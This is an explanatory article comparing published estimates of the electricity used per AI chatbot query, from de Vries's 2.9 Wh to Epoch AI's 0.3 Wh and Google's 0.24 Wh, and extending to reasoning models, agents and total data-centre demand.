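- 100 trillion operations ÷ 99 trillion per second = about 1 second on one chip
- 1 second × 1,500 watts × 70% = 1,050 watt-seconds, or about 0.3 Wh

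A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three-quarters of an English word. A 500-token answer is therefore nearly 400 words long, almost twice the average in a large collection of chatbot conversations that Epoch AI consulted.

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and writing one token takes about two operations for each parameter in use. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. Epoch AI's best guess was 200 billion parameters, but it based its calculation on 400 billion, the top of its range. It also assumed GPT-4o is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Open models of this type use from about a twentieth to just over a quarter of their parameters, and Epoch AI assumed a quarter, or 100 billion.

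The chip is NVIDIA's H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second. Chips generating text run far below their peak because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory, so Epoch AI assumed 10% of peak, or 99 trillion. It checked this against the price of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model hosted by many competing companies. These companies charged about $3.50 per million tokens, enough to rent an H100 for an hour and three-quarters. To produce a million tokens in that time, the chip must average about 130 trillion operations a second, or more if part of the price is profit. The 10% assumption therefore probably makes the energy estimate too high, if anything.

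An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Adding its share of the rest of the server's power brings this to 1,275 watts, and cooling and power losses bring it to about 1,500. The 70% figure comes from experiments by Microsoft researchers, who found that GPUs answering a steady stream of requests typically draw 60 to 80% of their rated power.

### What moves the result

The result changes in proportion to most of these inputs, so an answer half as long takes about half the energy. Under other assumptions about model size, answer length and chip use, Epoch AI got estimates from 0.1 to 4 Wh. The old 2.9 Wh figure is inside that range, but reaching it requires several unfavourable assumptions at once.

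Long inputs make a larger difference. Before answering, the model processes the whole prompt and computes how its tokens relate to each other, and for long prompts this computation grows faster than the prompt's length. Epoch AI estimated about 2.5 Wh for a 10,000-token prompt, the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh for 100,000 tokens, or about 200 pages. The model stores the results, so it does not repeat this computation for later messages in the same chat.

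The 40 Wh figure is less certain than the others. The same method gives about 4,000 Wh for a prompt of a million tokens, yet Google has accepted prompts of that length since Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI concluded that Google had almost certainly found a more efficient way to process them, but did not know whether OpenAI had.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. In an informal test with five questions, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini generated about 1,400 tokens per answer and GPT-4o generated 540.

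Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh per query leaves out training. It estimated that training models comparable to GPT-4o used 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 50 gigawatt-hours. If GPT-4o had answered all of ChatGPT's billion daily messages for nine months, its training would add a little under 0.2 Wh to each message.

### Why the old figure was ten times higher

The SemiAnalysis cost model behind de Vries's 2.9 Wh estimate assumed 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per query, equivalent to a 3,000-word prompt and a 1,500-word answer. Few people type prompts that long into a chatbot. Epoch AI considered the assumed token counts the most important difference between its estimate and de Vries's.

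In the old model, the answer is four times as long as Epoch AI's, and the language model has 175 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion. These two differences account for a factor of seven. The rest of the gap is the net effect of several other changes. Epoch AI assumed newer chips and servers running at 70% of full power, which lowered its figure, but it also counted cooling, which de Vries had not.

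If energy is proportional to output, shortening the answer to 500 tokens would by itself cut the estimate from 2.9 Wh to about 0.7 Wh. So progress in chips and models explains only part of the drop from 2.9 to 0.3 Wh. The 2.9 Wh figure was probably too high for an ordinary ChatGPT query even when SemiAnalysis published its model.

### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He did not explain how the figure was calculated or say what it includes beyond the chips, such as the rest of the server, idle machines or cooling. The figure is plausible because it is close to Epoch AI's, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

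Google published a much better documented figure two months later. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) put the median text prompt in the Gemini app at 0.24 Wh in May 2025. They measured the power used by the machines that serve Gemini, added the building's overhead and divided by the number of prompts. Of the 0.24 Wh, AI chips used 0.14, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle machines kept ready for surges 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02.

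They also calculated 0.10 Wh for the same service using a narrower boundary, closer to that of most published benchmarks. This figure counts only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres. A reader who saw the two figures without their boundaries might think they described two chatbots, one more than twice as efficient as the other.

Google calculates its "median" by averaging the energy per prompt for each of its models, ranking the models by that average, and reporting the value for the model that served the middle prompt. It chose this method because a small share of prompts, with long texts or on little-used models, uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort a picture of typical use. Those prompts still add to Google's electricity use, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would underestimate the total. The figure also excludes training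 and users' devices, and Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) notes that it does not cover image or video generation.

Elsworth and colleagues reported that the median energy use of a Gemini prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, mostly because of changes to the models. That implies a median of about 8 Wh in May 2024, nearly three times de Vries's estimate for ChatGPT. High estimates for early chatbots were therefore not absurd, even if the 2.9 Wh figure relied on absurd token assumptions.

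### Estimates for short and long queries

In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, simulated queries to large open models on busy H100 servers. For ordinary queries, with a median answer of 300 tokens, they estimated a median of 0.31 Wh, with the middle half of results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For long reasoning queries, with a median output of 5,000 tokens, they estimated a median of 3.91 Wh, with the middle half between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh.

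They calculated that a billion ordinary queries would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, an average of 0.73 Wh each, which is more than twice the median. Part of the difference comes from a 31% allowance for spare machines, uneven demand and networking, and the rest comes from long answers, which raise the average. If one query in ten is a long reasoning query, the average rises to about 1.7 Wh.

In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) estimated the energy use of commercial models from outside the companies that run them. They inferred what hardware each service runs on and multiplied its power by the response time. They estimated that a short GPT-4o query used 0.42 Wh and one with 10,000 tokens of input used 1.8 Wh, below Epoch AI's 2.5 Wh. For OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the estimates were 7 Wh for a short query and 39 Wh for a long one.

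The weak point of this method is its assumption about batching, in which a server works on several queries at once and so divides its power among them. Jegham and colleagues assumed batches of eight and considered four to 16 realistic. Their formula divides by the batch size, so that range alone would put the short GPT-4o query between about 0.2 and 0.8 Wh.

| Source | Query | Wh | What the figure includes |
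|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries | ChatGPT, early 2023 | at most 2.9 | servers at full power |
| Epoch AI | GPT-4o, 500-token answer | 0.3 | servers, cooling and other overhead |
| Altman | average ChatGPT query | 0.34 | not stated |
| Elsworth and colleagues | median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | servers, idle machines, overhead |
| Elsworth and colleagues | the same, narrow boundary | 0.10 | AI chips in the most efficient data centres |
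| Oviedo and colleagues | ordinary query, large open models | 0.31 | servers, overhead |
| Oviedo and colleagues | long reasoning query | 3.91 | servers, overhead |
| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4o, 300-token answer | 0.42 | servers, overhead |
| Jegham and colleagues | o3, 10,000-token input | 39 | servers, overhead |

The agreement around 0.3 Wh is good evidence, but the estimates are less independent than they look. Epoch AI and Oviedo et al. both assumed H100 chips and took the 70% power level partly from the same Microsoft experiments. Google's figure is the strongest evidence because it is based on measurements from a working service.

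### The higher estimates

Some published figures are far above 0.3 Wh. Peters (2025) reported in Fast Company that one outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 40 Wh per prompt. EcoLogits, a calculator for the environmental impact of AI services, gives 1.8 to 7 Wh for an answer of only 50 tokens, according to Elsworth and colleagues.

Oviedo and colleagues argue that many high figures come from tests that do not resemble a commercial service. The AI Energy Score, a public benchmark, runs one query at a time and measured 1.72 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized open model. Two other groups measured 0.04 and 0.08 Wh for the same model under conditions closer to those of a busy service. This argument is persuasive, even though the researchers work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low numbers.

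Some high estimates remain plausible even after accounting for batching. For DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, Oviedo and colleagues estimated a median of 10.6 Wh per long query. They also cite a benchmark that measured about 7.5 Wh for outputs averaging 11,000 tokens on newer, more efficient chips. An estimate of 40 Wh is much too high for an everyday question but plausible for a demanding one. The averages from OpenAI and Google do not show how common demanding queries are, because neither company has published how energy use varies across its queries.

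### From chat to agents

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) presents the fullest collection of these estimates, an open database compiled in October 2026. It has 134 entries from 13 sources. Of the 132 entries that give an energy value, 127 include the AI chips and 112 include the rest of the server, but only one, Google's, fully includes idle machines. None of the per-task estimates includes hardware manufacturing.

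Bahi adjusted the figures to a common boundary of servers plus building overhead, and took the median of the most relevant estimates for each task:

| Task | Wh | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task delegated to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |

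A chat about a document of roughly 10,000 tokens comes to 2.9 Wh, which happens to be the figure people once quoted for any ChatGPT request.

Estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, but the five that describe ChatGPT, Gemini or a typical large commercial model are all between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The other rows have much weaker support. Jegham and colleagues supplied nine of the ten estimates used for the reasoning value, and the video value comes from open models.

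The estimate of 150 Wh for a coding task combines one analyst's usage logs with assumed values for the energy used per token. An agent calls its model many times and rereads a growing record of its work at each call. No provider has disclosed how much energy that rereading takes, and the analyst's assumptions ranged from 1% to 25% of the energy for fresh input.

Even so, the estimates could be considerably wrong and agents would still use much more energy than chat. Bahi's example of a day's use has 20 short answers, three reasoning answers, one long document, two images and one agent task. The total is 176 Wh, of which the agent task uses 85%. If a billion people each asked 20 short questions and delegated ten agent tasks a day, they would use about 550 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres in 2026.

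### The IEA's new comparison

In January 2024 the IEA estimated that AI-powered search would use almost 10 TWh of additional electricity a year. In April 2026 it wrote that answering all conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use.

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) calculates that 10 billion queries a day at 1 Wh each would use 3.65 TWh a year. The agency cited Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per query and Altman's of 0.34 Wh, and described 1 Wh as a generous average that allows for some heavier work. At 0.3 Wh, the total would be 1.1 TWh a year. The new calculation assumes slightly more queries than the old one, so its total is lower only because it assumes less energy per query.

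The IEA now emphasises that energy use varies by task. It wrote that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while tasks involving video, reasoning or agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. Its indicative figures, which cover only GPUs, range from 0.05 Wh for text from a medium-sized model to about 50 Wh for an agent that reasons and makes four to six calls to its model.

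### The electricity that chatbots do not explain

The IEA compared its 3.65 TWh figure for text queries with the 485 TWh that all data centres used in 2025. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, compared it with the 155 TWh used by AI-focused data centres. Text queries account for about 2% of the AI-focused total, and Ritchie asked what used the other 98%.

Raising the energy per query does not close the gap. The share would be 4% at 1.7 Wh, the average implied by Oviedo and colleagues' mix of short and long queries, and 7% at the old 2.9 Wh. The calculation also assumes more queries than the 2.5 billion a day that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in mid-2025. At Altman's 0.34 Wh each, ChatGPT's reported queries would use 0.3 TWh a year, or 0.2% of the total.

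Training is an obvious candidate to explain the gap. Ritchie notes that xAI's Grok 4 reportedly took 0.31 TWh to train, and that even some of the largest models are said to need less than 1 TWh. Filling the gap would take a great many such runs, though figures for a finished model may leave out the experiments that led to it. The IEA wrote that the balance of AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference", but Oviedo and colleagues list training among the greatest strains AI puts on power grids.

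Video generation and agents use enough energy per task to add substantially to total demand, but only at very high volumes. At Bahi's values, 50 TWh a year would power about 1.1 billion short videos or 900 million delegated coding tasks every day. Some of that volume may come from business customers, whose use is not fully covered by public figures.

Ritchie's preferred explanation is AI that runs without anyone opening a chatbot, in search summaries, social media feeds, advertising, content moderation and translation. This is plausible because such systems act on almost everything people do online, but it is hard to test. A simple text classification takes only about 0.002 Wh in Bahi's database, so such small models would have to run tens of trillions of times a day to use 50 TWh. Larger models would need fewer runs, but companies publish neither the number of runs nor the energy each one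 takes.

Some of the remainder may arise because the 155 TWh counts everything in the building, including ordinary servers and idle machines. Idle machines made up only about 10% of Google's energy per prompt, so they are unlikely to explain much unless other companies leave far more equipment idle.

The IEA pointed out that no company that disclosed its energy per query has explained how it will divide its planned capacity among training, chat, video, agents and other work. In its June presentation, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the IEA inferred from the scale of investment and projected electricity use that new uses such as agents will grow rapidly.
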